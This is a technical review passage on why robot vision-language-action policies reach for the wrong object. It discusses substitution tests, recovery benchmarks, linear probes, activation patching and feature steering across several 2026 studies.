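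The controller might have made the grasp so easy that any downward movement would work. To check this, the researchers ran a larger test on a fuller version of the system with further corrections. They replaced the policy's movements after the handover with a standard motion that lowered and closed the hand. Grasp success fell from 98.6% to 44.0%, so the policy's own skill mattered.

The same method can expose a real lack of skill. With the full system, π0.5 completed a moka-pot task in 49 of 50 attempts, while OpenVLA-OFT and GR00T N1.7 each completed it in 2 of 50. Their remaining failures came mostly after the handover, when the hand was already near the right object.

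The test still doesn't show why an unassisted policy went to the wrong place. In simulation, the controller used exact object positions, so it corrected the policy whether it had chosen the wrong object or misjudged the location of the right one. The controller also gave the wrist camera a close view of the requested object, which could have fixed a perception error.

### Familiar movements that still track objects

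A robot may fail all these tests because it isn't pursuing any object. Chen and colleagues examined this possibility in the 381 altered attempts mentioned earlier, all by π0.5 on LIBERO tasks. An annotator watched each attempt and compared it with the original task, the changed task and the other tasks in the training data. The robot followed the original task in 52% of attempts, followed another training task in 15%, and combined parts of several tasks in about 1%. It carried out the changed task, at least approximately, in 27% and showed no coherent behaviour in 4%.

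The labels are a fairly reliable description of what the arm did. A second annotator independently labelled 117 of the attempts and agreed with the first in 91% of cases on whether the robot had fallen back on familiar, "retrieval-like" behaviour. For one group of tasks, the researchers also used an automatic comparison of the robot's movements with the demonstrations, and the closest demonstration matched the human label in 87 of 99 usable cases.

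Some of the changes show that the instruction affected what π0.5 did. When the researchers changed several parts of an instruction at once, such as the object and the destination, π0.5 carried out a different training task in 21 of 30 attempts. A policy that ignored the instruction would have continued with the original task. When they changed only the verb, π0.5 continued with the original task in 27 of 33 attempts.

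Changing the scene shows whether the arm is tracking an object or replaying a fixed motion. When the researchers swapped the requested object with another one but kept the instruction the same, π0.5 chose the same position as before in 25 of 30 attempts. When they instead moved the requested object ten centimetres, the arm followed it in 25 of 30 attempts. Both results are consistent with the combined test described earlier, in which the arm tracked whichever object was in the familiar slot.

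"Go to whatever stands around here" describes this behaviour better than a preference for a particular object or a recorded movement. By the rule suggested earlier, this could count as a goal, but a very local one. Larger shifts would show how far the arm will follow. SmolVLA's failures on held-out object-region pairings may have had a similar cause.

Changes in appearance seem to have had less effect. On the Object tasks, π0.5 succeeded in 98.6% of attempts in the original scenes and in 94.4% after the researchers changed how objects looked, but in only 18.2% after they swapped the objects' positions. On the Long tasks, which have several steps, changing appearance reduced success more, from 91.8% to 66.8%.

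Retraining also gives a clue to the cause. After Chen and colleagues retrained π0.5 with the kind of matched demonstrations described earlier, the share of retrieval-like attempts fell from 69% to 47%. In one set of tasks, when the instruction gave a new destination, π0.5 completed the original placement in 29 of 30 attempts before retraining and 3 of 30 afterward. But when the instruction named a new object instead of the usual black bowl, the retrained robot still picked up the bowl. The added demonstrations in that set varied the layout but always named the bowl, so π0.5 could learn to reproduce them without using the object's name.

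### The empty gripper

A robot's response to a failed grasp also tests whether it is pursuing an outcome. If its aim is to put a bowl on a plate, it should go back for a bowl it has dropped. *LIBERO-Recover* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes an arm that missed a black bowl and then carried its empty gripper towards the plate. In another example, a robot told to open a drawer made a placing movement near a plate without having opened the drawer.

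These movements look like steps in a learned sequence, each following the last whether or not it worked. But the arm with the empty gripper could have had the right goal and failed to detect that it was holding nothing. If a successful grasp would have held the bowl by its thin rim, the finger positions might be hard to tell apart from those of a miss. An experimenter could test this by making the miss obvious, for instance by moving the bowl to a clearly visible place far from the hand. If the arm still went to the plate, that would be better evidence that it was following a learned sequence. The two examples are illustrations, and the researchers give no rate for either behaviour.

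The benchmark measures recovery in general. It contains 2,178 situations taken from actual failures of six policies in simulation, grouped by what the robot has to do next. Each test starts from the failed state and requires the policy to complete the original task. The table shows π0's success rates on two groups of tasks.

| What recovery requires | Object tasks | Goal tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Trying the same action again | 56.4% | 50.6% |
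| Adapting the action to a small change | 41.9% | 21.9% |
| First restoring the object to a usable state | 24.6% | 5.9% |
| First clearing or restoring something else | 8.4% | 2.7% |

A successful retry is only weak evidence of a persistent goal. If the object hasn't moved, the scene looks much like the start of a normal attempt, and a policy without memory can begin again. Clearing an obstacle before returning to the target would be stronger evidence, because it requires a different action to reach the same result. The policies rarely did this. Still, failure at the harder levels doesn't show that a goal is absent, since a robot may lack the skill to set a fallen pot upright or may not infer that it has to.

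Some of the difficulty comes from how often the policies receive images and whether they also see earlier ones. Recovery rates fell as Liu and colleagues increased the number of movements between images from 4 to 32. Giving OpenVLA-OFT earlier images along with the current one raised its recovery rate on the Goal tasks from 24.6% to 30.0%. An arm that continues after a miss may therefore be acting on old information, which is a different fault from having no goal.

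### Replacing only the target signal

In *NI-ACT*, Li, Lee and colleagues (2026) ran a substitution test in which the target could not be inferred from the scene. They placed three coloured cubes around a simulated arm, in three of seven possible directions. In the 207 training demonstrations, the arm went to each of the three cubes once in each of 69 layouts, so a policy could not do well by learning to go to one particular cube in each layout.

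The target came from brain activity instead of words. Earlier experiments had recorded neurons in a monkey's motor cortex while the monkey reached in different directions. A decoder turned a one-second recording into a code for the intended direction, and the policy received this code once, before the robot arm moved. The policy then used its cameras and joint readings to guide the reach. The monkey never controlled the arm, and the researchers matched recordings to robot scenes afterwards, by direction.

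The arm's choice was scored by which cube was nearest its hand when the gripper closed. Its skill was scored by whether it lifted the intended cube at least ten centimetres. With the correct signal, the arm chose the right cube in all 30 scenes and lifted it in 27, so the three failures were in completing the grasp.

The researchers then repeated the 30 scenes with the same policy and cubes but a signal for another direction. In 14 scenes the new signal pointed to an empty place, so it could not redirect the arm to another cube. In the other 16, the arm lifted the newly indicated cube 13 times, lifted nothing three times, and never lifted the original target. Since only the signal had changed, it must have determined which cube the arm lifted.

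Grasping skill also varied while the choice of cube stayed the same. Li and colleagues trained two more policies that received simpler versions of the signal. One received only the most likely of the seven directions, and the other received the direction as a pair of coordinates. Both chose the right cube in all 30 scenes, but they completed only 21 and 19 grasps.

The task was easier than following a spoken request because the signal gave a direction, so the policy never had to connect a word to an object. The policy had also needed the signal to succeed in training. Most familiar LIBERO scenes don't require the instruction in this way, and when Jiang and colleagues changed the requested object in familiar real scenes, GR00T N1.7 rarely switched to the new one.

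## Reading the target from the network's internal activity

When a robot lifts the blue mug after being asked for the red one, the word "red" may have been lost partway through its network, or it may still have been present while something else determined where the arm went. Researchers who can run the network themselves can record its internal activity and test whether that activity still identifies the requested object.

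### How a linear probe works

A vision-language-action model splits its input into tokens, each standing for a piece of a word, a patch of a camera image or a reading of the robot's own state. Every layer of the network represents each token as a long list of numbers. A linear probe is a classifier that multiplies these numbers by learned weights and adds up the results to get a score for each possible answer.

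To build a probe for the requested object, researchers give the policy many known requests and record the activity at one layer. They fit the probe's weights so that the named object gets the highest score, leaving the policy unchanged. Then they test the probe on recordings they did not use for fitting. If it beats chance, that layer contains information about the requested object that a weighted sum can extract.

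The probe can therefore help show whether a policy had the right information when it acted on the wrong object. Jiang and colleagues combined such probes with the requests mentioned earlier for a different visible object.

### What the policies did

They tested π0.5 and GR00T N1.7, along with FastWAM and LingBot-VA, two policies that also learn to predict future camera images. The simulated scenes came from LIBERO's Object tasks, and the real ones were six tabletop layouts. In the table, "headed for" means the robot made a committed approach to the object or tried to handle it.

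| Setting | Policy | Headed for requested object | Headed for original object | Completed requested task | Completed original task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulation | π0.5 | 13.0% | 86.5% | 11.5% | 69.5% |
| Simulation | GR00T N1.7 | 1.3% | 96.5% | 0.5% | 90.9% |
| Simulation | FastWAM | 0.5% | 98.3% | 0.0% | 95.0% |
| Simulation | LingBot-VA | 1.8% | 96.3% | 1.3% | 84.4% |
| Real robot | π0.5 | 10.8% | 80.8% | 5.8% | 74.2% |
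| Real robot | GR00T N1.7 | 4.2% | 94.2% | 3.3% | 90.8% |

Lack of skill is a poor explanation for the simulated results. The training data included every object, and when π0.5 headed for the requested object, it finished the task about 88% of the time, compared with 80% for the original object.

The policies still responded to some changes in wording. Jiang and colleagues also replaced the object names with random nouns, or the whole instruction with an unrelated sentence, and counted how often the robot still completed the original task. On the Object tasks, π0.5's success rate fell from 98.2% to 96.6% with random nouns and to 64.9% with unrelated sentences. On the Goal tasks, it fell further, from 98.0% to 81.5% and 11.7%. These drops show only that the text affected behaviour, because an unfamiliar sentence can disrupt a movement even if the policy hasn't linked any word to an object.

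### What the probes recovered

For the probes, the researchers paired each of ten simulated scenes with six requests, which gave 60 combinations, and each of six real scenes with six requests, which gave 36. They ran π0.5 and GR00T N1.7 on every combination and averaged the activity of the instruction tokens at each layer. They then fitted the probe by minimising

‖XW + 1bᵀ − Y‖² + λ‖W‖².

Each row of X holds the activity for one combination, and the matching row of Y has a 1 for the requested object and 0s for the others. W and b are the probe's weights and offsets, and λ sets how strongly large weights are penalised. With so few examples and so many numbers in each, a probe can fit almost any set of labels, so only its accuracy on held-out combinations is informative.

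The probes identified the requested object almost perfectly on held-out combinations in both models and both settings, before and after fine-tuning on these tasks. Jiang and colleagues conclude that the policies had not completely lost the target's identity in the probed layers.

That conclusion is sound but narrow. Every request had the form "pick up the milk and place it in the basket", and only the object's name changed. The probes took the tokens of that sentence as input, so a program that searched the text for "milk" or "ketchup" would have scored 100% without any camera image. The result shows that the network had encoded the word, but not that it had found the milk on the table. Jiang and colleagues also say that their probes do not establish correct visual grounding.

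A second set of probes identified the scene from the same instruction tokens, again almost perfectly. This is more surprising because all six real scenes used the same six requests, so the wording gave no clue to the scene. The instruction tokens must have taken in information from elsewhere, most likely the camera images. But this result doesn't show that the tokens also encode which object in the scene is the milk.

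### Following the word towards the action

Jiang and colleagues then tested whether the new name affected the movement itself. Their four policies start from random numbers and refine them over several steps into a sequence of movements. Normally, each step converts only the final layer's activity into a movement. The researchers applied the same conversion to earlier layers to get a provisional movement from each, a method they call an action lens.

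For each policy, they took the camera images and robot states from one successful attempt and recomputed the movements with different instructions, keeping everything else the same. They measured the change as

D = (1/d) ‖â_new − â_original‖²,

where the two â terms are the provisional movements and d is the number of values in each. Unrelated sentences generally produced the largest changes, the names of other visible objects smaller ones, and the names of absent objects the smallest. The new name therefore influenced the computation of the movement.

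D measures the size of a change but not its direction. A provisional movement could become slower or less steady without turning towards the requested object. Comparing each provisional movement with the directions to the two objects would be more useful for diagnosis, because it would show whether the new name shifted the movement towards the requested object but was outweighed by a stronger influence.

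Next, they estimated how much the instruction tokens contributed to the movement. In each layer, a token takes in information from other tokens in proportion to numbers called attention weights. The researchers multiplied what each input token sent to each action token by its attention weight and added up the results over all layers, giving a vector e for each pair. Input token j's share of the contribution to action token i is then

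s_ij = ‖e_ij‖ / Σ_k ‖e_ik‖,

where k runs over all the input tokens. For π0.5, the instruction's total share was 25.6% to 27.9% on LIBERO, about 1.7% on RoboTwin 2.0, a simulated benchmark for two-armed robots, and 9.7% on the real robot. For GR00T N1.7 the figures were 18.5% to 23.4%, about 12% and 13.5%.

A small contribution can still be decisive, although they describe these contributions as weak. On RoboTwin, where the instruction contributed only 1.7%, unrelated sentences cut π0.5's success from 72.8% to 48.9%. On LIBERO, the instruction's share stayed within a narrow range, although the Goal tasks depended on the instruction much more than the Object tasks did. The measure also counts information that image tokens had already absorbed from the words as part of the images' contribution. It is therefore a poor guide to whether the instruction controls the choice of object.

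### The two sauces

In a more direct test of the link between word and object, the researchers asked π0.5 for the BBQ sauce in a simulated scene where it had learned to pick up the tomato sauce. Attention from the words "BBQ sauce" to the camera image stayed on the tomato sauce, and the arm grasped the tomato sauce whichever sauce the instruction named.

This could be a binding failure, in which the network tied "BBQ sauce" to the wrong container. It could also be a wrong goal, if a habit of taking the tomato sauce in this scene drew both the attention and the arm to it, or a perception error, if the network could not tell the two containers apart. Jiang and colleagues present the example as representative and do not claim that attention caused the failure.

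Asking the robot for the butter would help narrow this down, because the butter is in the same scene and shares neither a name nor a shape with the tomato sauce. If attention from "butter" went to the butter but the arm still took the tomato sauce, the network would probably have linked the word to the right object, and a habit or replayed motion would better explain the error. If attention from "butter" also stayed on the tomato sauce, confusion between similar sauces would be unlikely, but a binding failure or a habit would still be possible.

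### From grouping by object to grouping by scene

Fine-tuning also changed how the instruction activity was organised. Jiang and colleagues mapped the activity with UMAP, which plots high-dimensional data in two dimensions and tries to keep similar items close together. Before fine-tuning, π0.5's activity grouped mainly by requested object in all the layers they mapped. Afterwards, it still grouped by object in the first layer but grouped by scene in the middle layers. In the last layer it was more scattered, though some grouping by object remained.

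To measure the shift, they broke the activity from before and after fine-tuning into the same 12 components. For each component they calculated how much of its variation the scene explained (R²_S), how much the target explained (R²_T), and how much both explained together (R²_ST). The part that only one of them could explain is

U_scene = R²_ST − R²_T  and  U_target = R²_ST − R²_S.

After fine-tuning, U_scene rose and U_target fell for all 12 components at every analysed layer from the second onward. The requested object could still be recovered, but it accounted for less of the variation.

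The shift in activity towards the scene is consistent with a policy that has learned to choose its target from the scene. But any policy, including one that follows instructions well, has to take in more about the scene as it learns to act there. A policy fine-tuned on the same scenes, with demonstrations of every object in each, would be a useful comparison. If its activity shifted towards the scene just as much, the shift would be weak evidence about why π0.5 went to the wrong object. Jiang and colleagues describe the shift as consistent with the preference for the original target and do not claim a causal link.

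### When a high score means little

Researchers who study language models have already worked through many of these problems. In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) asked whether an accurate probe reveals something about the network or has merely learned the task. They trained probes to identify parts of speech, such as noun or verb, then trained the same kind of probe to predict a random label fixed for each word. They call the difference between the two accuracies selectivity.

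| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The linear probe and the neural network probe were about equally accurate on parts of speech, but the neural network probe could learn almost any labelling of the words, so its accuracy is much weaker evidence about the language model. This is one reason to prefer linear probes.

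The same control shows that the target probe had an easy task on the robot requests. If someone gave the ten object names arbitrary labels, a probe could learn "milk is 7" as easily as "milk is milk". Selectivity would be close to zero, because the probe only has to recognise the word. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) makes a related objection to the method itself, arguing that such a control task is an unnatural comparison for language because the best model for it is a pure memoriser.

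*Probing Classifiers* (Belinkov, 2021) reviews further reasons for caution. Probes can extract a surprising amount from networks with random weights, and they can recover a property that was useless for the task the network learned. Above all, researchers train the probe separately from the network, so the probe's accuracy does not show that the network uses the same information. *Not All Features Are Created Equal* (2026) found that, in π0.5, changing the object's name did not change where the arm ended up, even though task information was decodable.

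*Do VLAs Understand and Adapt to the Objects They Handle* (Xu, 2026) illustrates the gap between having information and using it. Xu trained separate probes for weight on the object-name tokens, camera-image tokens and action tokens of seven policies, then tested them on objects left out of the probes' training so that memorising names could not help. From the object-name tokens, the probes picked the heavier of two objects about 69% of the time, against 50% by chance.

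Xu then made containers in LIBERO heavier, for example raising a milk carton from 31.7 to 308.9 grams, and signalled the change in the instruction or the image. For most policies, lifting movements changed no more than they normally varied between repeated attempts with the original containers. SmolVLA lifted more slowly when the instruction included the word "full", but slowed just as much for "empty". The probes used the general pretrained models, while the lifting tests used versions fine-tuned for LIBERO, so fine-tuning may have removed some of the information.

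### Accurate readings that barely respond

A probe can also track an object accurately in ordinary attempts without responding much to the object itself. In *Natural State-Prediction Accuracy Can Hide Weak Controlled Responsiveness in VLA Readouts*, Kim, Son and colleagues (2026) tested this with a simulated drawer and faucet. They fitted linear readouts, which work like probes but predict a number, to image activity from SmolVLA and OpenVLA. The readouts estimated how far the drawer was open or the faucet had turned.

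In an ordinary attempt, the drawer opens as the arm pulls back, so the arm's pose gives away the drawer's position. The researchers broke this link by combining four arm poses with six positions of the drawer or faucet, for each of 12 new starting arrangements. They then calculated the gain,

G = (change in the predicted position) / (change in the actual position),

between the two ends of the range, with the arm's pose fixed. A gain of 1 means that the prediction moved as far as the object did, and 0 means that it did not move.

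| Object and range | Model | Average error in ordinary attempts | Average error in controlled scenes | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drawer, 160 mm | SmolVLA | 5.6 mm | 74.2 mm | 0.18 |
| Drawer, 160 mm | OpenVLA | 3.9 mm | 75.9 mm | 0.15 |
| Faucet, 80° | SmolVLA | 4.4° | 38.4° | 0.02 |
| Faucet, 80° | OpenVLA | 3.3° | 37.1° | 0.05 |

When the drawer moved 160 mm, the SmolVLA readout moved about 29 mm. In the controlled scenes, always answering "100 mm" would have given an average error of about 51 mm, smaller than the readout's. Without any image, elapsed time and the arm's configuration predicted the drawer's position in ordinary attempts to within 1.5 mm on average. The readouts could therefore have done well on those attempts by relying on the arm, though this doesn't prove that they did.

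The network contained some of the information missing from the main readouts, which averaged activity over the whole image. When Kim and colleagues averaged only the tokens covering the drawer, in a separate set of development scenes, the gain rose from 0.20 to 0.52 for SmolVLA and from 0.15 to 0.51 for OpenVLA. The improvement was much smaller for the faucet.

The controlled scenes also had a weakness, since a shut drawer beside an arm in mid-pull is an unusual sight. Kim and colleagues say they cannot separate the effects of unfamiliar combinations from those of the network's activity or the readout's choice of features. The result also did not clearly extend to a mug whose position varied. The mug readout had a low gain of 0.14, but it was already inaccurate in ordinary attempts, with an average error of 128 mm.

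### Misreading a failed attempt

These results matter most when researchers apply a probe to failures. Kim and colleagues also ran a SmolVLA policy 20 times on a drawer-opening task, and it failed seven times. At the last reading of each failed attempt, the drawer was fully shut, but the readout indicated that it was 97 to 125 mm open.

The readout was a separate classifier whose output the policy never received, so a reading of "open" does not establish a perception error in which the robot stopped trying because it registered the drawer as open. Late in a successful attempt the drawer is usually open, so the readout may have learned to predict an open drawer from the arm's pose or other signs of progress. Early in the attempts, the readout was slightly more accurate in the failures than in the successes.

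A poor readout doesn't show that the policy failed to perceive the target either. On a task with a stove, the readout's gain was close to zero, yet the policy succeeded in 1,128 of 1,216 runs from 16 starting arrangements. Evidently, the policy either had the information the readout missed or didn't need it.

A probe trained only on successful attempts could learn to infer the target from the arm's pose, because in those attempts the arm moves towards the requested object. In a failed attempt, the probe would then predict whichever object the arm was approaching, and researchers might conclude that the network had selected that object as its goal. Applying the probe before the arm moves would avoid this problem.

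Elapsed time can mislead in a similar way. *FailPatch* (2026) trained linear probes to distinguish activity before the start of a failure from activity during and after it, within the same failed attempts. It never split an attempt between the training and test sets. Balanced accuracy, for which chance is 0.5, was 0.73 with visual features and 0.74 with features from the part of the network that generates actions. But the activity before a failure always comes earlier in the attempt, so a probe could score well partly by detecting how far the attempt had progressed.

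*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) controlled for a similar problem in language models by shuffling the real labels only among states at the same position in a chain of reasoning. Position therefore could not explain any advantage of the real labels over the shuffled ones. The real labels still scored higher, by an average of 0.28 in one model and 0.26 in another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A robot study could likewise shuffle labels only among moments at the same stage of an attempt.

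### A more useful probe for the mug

A probe can separate the explanations for a wrong-object failure only if it recovers what the network registered about each object, as well as the word in the request. Researchers should run it on failed trials, using image tokens from the objects' locations. The table shows the probe readings that each explanation predicts when someone asks for the red mug and the robot lifts the blue one.

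| Explanation | Requested colour | Colour of each mug | Position of each mug |
|---|---|---|---|
| Habit of lifting the blue mug | Red | Correct | Correct |
| Colours swapped | Red | Swapped | Correct |
| Red mug mislocated | Red | Correct | Red mug placed where the blue one stands |
| Binding failure | Red | Correct | Correct |
| Control error | Red | Correct | Correct |

The first column is the same throughout, so a probe on instruction tokens alone cannot distinguish these explanations. Researchers could use the other two columns to identify a perception error. To make those columns reliable, they would train the probe on scenes in which colour, position, request and arm pose vary independently, and test it on new combinations. They would then apply it without retraining to failed attempts and matched successes.

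*ProbeAct* (2026) already does part of this. It estimates the three-dimensional positions of task-relevant objects from a policy's internal activity and uses them to detect and recover from failures. Its probe is a four-layer neural network, so it needs stricter controls than a linear probe. The probe also outputs an unordered set of positions, so on its own it would locate two mugs without showing which one the policy represented as red.

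Other probes predict the type of failure. In *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a small neural network on camera and instruction activity to choose among ten types, including acting on the wrong object and failing to grasp the right one. Acting on the wrong object made up 37.0% of GR00T N1.7's 1,258 failures on LIBERO-X, a harder variant of LIBERO, but only 1.2% of its 254 failures on a real robot. A Gemini model labelled the failures from videos of the attempts, so the probe learned to predict what a failure would look like on video. Acting on the wrong object out of habit would get the same label as doing so because of a colour mix-up.

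Even perfect readings could not distinguish a habit from a binding failure, because in both cases the network represents the word, colours and positions correctly. A control error could produce the same readings, but the arm's path can often rule it out. To tell a habit from a binding failure, researchers need to find out which information determines the reach. They can do this by changing the network's internal activity during an attempt, for example with activation patching, which copies activity from one run into another.

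## Changing the network's internal activity

Probes show only that information is present in a network. Jiang and colleagues, for example, could identify the requested object from the internal activity of policies that usually went to a different object. To test whether a policy uses the information, researchers can change its internal activity during a run and see whether the movement changes.

### Patching the two-mug scene

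Activation patching needs two runs, a donor that supplies the activity and a recipient that takes it in. Suppose the red mug is on the left, the blue mug is on the right, and the robot follows requests correctly. The experiment has four steps:

1. Ask for the blue mug and record the network's activity. The arm reaches right.
2. Ask for the red mug in the same scene. The arm reaches left.
3. Repeat the request for the red mug, but at one layer replace the activity of one token, such as the colour word, with the recording from the first run. Let the network compute everything after that layer as usual.
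4. Compare the new movement with the first two.

If the arm now reaches right, the copied activity caused the change, because the image, the typed request and all the other activity at that layer stayed the same.

Steering also changes activity during a run, but it edits selected features or adds a chosen pattern instead of copying everything from another run.

A successful patch doesn't show what the copied activity represented. It could have represented the blue mug, in any position, or the place on the right.

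### Separating the object from its location

*Causal Analysis of Robot Foundation Models Enables Efficiency Gains* (2026) distinguishes three things that a patch might carry. V is the layout, which gives each object's location. S is the requested object. G is the target location, which the network has to work out from the other two:

G = V(S).

The researchers used donor runs that differed from the recipient in the request, the layout or both. The table applies their design to a recipient run in which the red mug is on the left and the robot is asked for the red mug, so the arm reaches left without patching.

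| What differs in the donor run | Patch carries the layout | Patch carries the requested object | Patch carries the target location |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blue requested, mugs exchanged | Reaches right | Reaches right | Reaches left |
| Blue requested, same layout | Reaches left | Reaches right | Reaches right |
| Red requested, mugs exchanged | Reaches right | Reaches left | Reaches right |

No two columns match, so running all three comparisons at one place in the network can show which kind of information the patch transfers there.

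The experiments used 13 pairs of household objects in mirrored layouts and more than 775,000 patches on three VLAs: π0.5, MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot. The researchers scored each patch by

E = ⟨τ_patch − τ_original, τ_other − τ_original⟩ / ‖τ_other − τ_original‖²,

where each τ is a predicted path of the hand and τ_other is the path when someone asks for the other object in the original scene. A score of 0 means no shift towards the other object, and 1 means a complete shift.

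In early layers, the image tokens followed the pattern for layout, with scores close to 1 for the more influential camera, and the token for the object's name followed the pattern for the requested object. In later layers, the text tokens followed the pattern for target location, even when the donor and recipient runs had identical words. The network had evidently combined the request with the scene by then and stored the result in the text tokens. In MolmoAct2, patching just four tokens at layer 18 produced 89% of the effect of patching all the text. The four were the object's name, a full stop and two instances of "the".

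The models differ in where they store the target location. In MolmoAct2 and MolmoBot, the image tokens come before the instruction and can't take in information from it. The image tokens in π0.5 can, and in the middle layers they also carried the target location. Patching them there can therefore redirect the arm without changing how the network represents either object, so image tokens don't necessarily reflect only perception.

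### What the action module receives

Each of these policies has a language-vision part that processes the images and words, and an action module that reads from the language-vision part's layers and generates the movement. In another experiment, the researchers patched only what the action module received, leaving the language-vision part's computation unchanged. Most of the influence passed through a narrow band of layers. Replacing three neighbouring connections shifted the path by about 70% in MolmoBot, over 70% in π0.5 and over 40% in MolmoAct2.

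When the donor run had a different request and layout but the same target location, the shift never exceeded 2.2%. This suggests that the action module receives a location to reach for. It could also have received the layout and the request separately and combined them itself, so the researchers patched the image tokens, the object's name and the text separately at those layers. With the target location unchanged, the shifts stayed within 5%, which supports the explanation that the module receives a location.

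The researchers applied all these patches at the first moment of an attempt, when both objects were in view. To test the finding over whole tasks, they trained MolmoBot with only three of its 36 connections to the action module. It succeeded in 46.7% of 3,000 simulated attempts, compared with 46.9% for the full model. Retraining may have rerouted information through the remaining connections, but the choice of connection still mattered. After equal amounts of further training, a version that kept only layer 24's connection averaged 44.5%, while one that kept only layer 12's averaged 17.8%.

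### Three places to redirect a reach

*Multi-Dimensional Featurizers Yield Fine-Grained Steering and Data Shaping in Robot Foundation Models* (2026) uses three similar sites in MolmoAct2 for steering. The researchers placed two objects at opposite ends of a table, so that the first predicted movements showed which one the robot was heading for. They asked for one object and edited the network's activity to send the arm to the other:

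- **The object's name, at layer 3:** the edit changed which object the robot was looking for.
- **63 image tokens covering the table, at layer 7:** the edit changed where the network registered each object.
- **The action-readout token, at layer 23:** the edit changed where the arm should go. This token comes at the end of the prompt, just before the model produces a movement.

Copying the full activity at any of these sites redirected the predicted reach. The researchers then tested how few features they could edit and still get most of the effect, and compared two ways of dividing the activity into features.

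A sparse autoencoder describes activity as a sum of a few patterns chosen from a large learned set. Each pattern is a single feature with one number for its strength. A block-sparse featurizer gives each feature several numbers, here three, so that one feature can represent something that varies in several ways, such as a position in space. Both reconstruct the activity x as

x̂ = Σ z_g D_g,

where D_g is the learned pattern for feature g. In a sparse autoencoder z_g is a single number, and in a block-sparse featurizer it is a short list of numbers. The researchers trained both on about 52 million recorded token activations from 45,344 robot episodes.

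For each redirection, a search added features until the edit reproduced at least 75% of the effect of full patching, then removed any that weren't needed. The researchers tested the chosen features on 52 held-out comparisons. They swapped the objects' positions to test the features at the name, changed the request to test those at the image tokens, and used a new pair of objects to test those at the readout token.

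| Site | Type of feature | Features edited, on average | Share of the patching effect reproduced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object's name | Sparse autoencoder | 3.50 | 81.9% |
| Object's name | Block-sparse | 2.15 | 83.8% |
| Image tokens | Sparse autoencoder | 36.25 | 97.3% |
| Image tokens | Block-sparse | 20.40 | 84.6% |
| Readout token | Sparse autoencoder | 1.00 | 98.2% |
| Readout token | Block-sparse | 1.00 | 99.7% |

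Block-sparse edits used fewer features at the first two sites, but each feature contains three numbers, so these edits changed more numbers overall (about 61 against 36 for the image tokens). More importantly for diagnosis, both methods worked at all three sites, so the finding doesn't depend on one way of dividing up the activity.

### Steering a moving arm

The researchers tested the name edit on a real robot's complete attempts to put an object in a basket, keeping the edit in place throughout. They used three pairs of objects, redirected the robot from each object to the other in its pair, and randomised the positions of the objects and basket.

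| Outcome in 60 trials | Sparse autoencoder | Block-sparse |
|---|---|---|
| Went for the redirected object | 88.3% | 100% |
| Grasped it | 83.3% | 96.7% |
| Put it in the basket | 75.0% | 93.3% |

The edit worked in both directions, so a fixed preference for one object in each pair could explain only half of the block-sparse result. A memorised movement is also an unlikely explanation, because the positions changed. The activity at the object's name must therefore have influenced which object the arm pursued.

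On video, these trials would look like a robot with the wrong goal. Someone asks for the banana, and the arm smoothly picks up the apple and delivers it. The cause is known here because the researchers changed the network's record of what it had to find without changing its images.

The researchers tested the edits to the image and readout tokens only in open loop, computing the first sequence of movements but not running complete attempts. As the arm moves, the objects shift in the image and the remaining distance changes, so a fixed edit would soon be out of date.

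### Tracing a recovery habit to its training data

The same study connects an internal feature to the demonstrations that taught a behaviour. One block-sparse feature in π0.5 was active in 56 of 81 moments when the robot was recovering from a missed grasp, and in none of 25 moments when it grasped successfully. The researchers used this feature to find similar recoveries in the training data, then retrained the policy without scoring its movements at those moments, which removed 1.38% of the training signal.

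To test the result, the researchers closed the gripper by hand before a grasp and timed how long the robot took to reopen it. After retraining, the average rose from 3.13 to 12.93 seconds over 15 trials. In 20 ordinary trials, the retrained robot always succeeded, while the original succeeded in 90%. A missing learned response explains the delay better than a failure to detect the closed, empty gripper, because the retrained robot had seen the same images in training as the original.

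### Replaying one task during another

*Not All Features Are Created Equal* describes patching at every step of an attempt. The researchers recorded the internal activity of π0.5's action module during one task, then copied it into a different task in a different scene. In 99.6% of 1,968 simulated episodes, the arm's movements were closer to those of the recorded task than to those of the assigned task. The effect was weaker in other policies, at 57.0% for GR00T N1.5 and 52.1% for SmolVLA.

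They repeated the experiment on a real arm with two tasks, stacking blocks and putting a soft toy in a bowl. The arm carried out the recorded task in 26 of 26 trials in one direction and 18 of 26 in the other. With random activity of the same size, it did so in only 1 of 48 trials, so a large disturbance alone doesn't explain the result. They then moved the object from the recorded task by 10 to 15 centimetres. In all 50 trials the patched arm went to the old position, where it either picked up whatever block was there or closed its gripper on nothing.

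The experiment shows that the action module's activity specifies a place or a movement, but it is weak evidence that the policy replays memorised motions on its own. The researchers conclude that the policy stores movements tied to fixed places. A simpler explanation is that the patch copied activity the network had computed when the object was in its old position. That activity would contain the old location even if the policy normally tracks objects well, and without the patch the arm did go to the moved object.

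The researchers also looked for the goal in the language-vision part. They replaced the instruction with meaningless filler of the same length, then edited the activity at the instruction's position in a single layer. The scene allowed ten tasks, so the image alone did not determine which one to do. The table gives π0.5's results over 150 simulated attempts per condition.

| Condition | Completed the chosen task |
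|---|---|
| True instruction | 139 |
| Filler, no edit | 12 |
| Filler, with activity copied from the true instruction | 137 |
| Filler, with one added pattern for the task | 113 |
| Filler, with a random pattern of the same size | 6 |
| Filler, with the edit for another task | 2 |

Edits of this kind also worked in SmolVLA, X-VLA and GR00T N1.5, but not in OpenVLA-OFT, which has no separate action module. The edits supplied a goal where there was none, so they did not have to override a real instruction or a strong habit, as they would in many wrong-object failures.

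### How much the words matter

*Not All Features Are Created Equal*, which covers over 420,000 rollouts of six policies, concludes that language matters most when the scene leaves the task unclear. Without an instruction, π0.5's success on LIBERO's Goal tasks fell from 92.6% to 5.8%. This conclusion agrees with the LIBERO tests without instructions described earlier. An earlier workshop abstract for the paper, based on over 25,000 rollouts of three policies, states that "vision completely dominates language" and reports that policies did as well with an empty instruction as with the correct one. The expanded results don't support such a broad claim.

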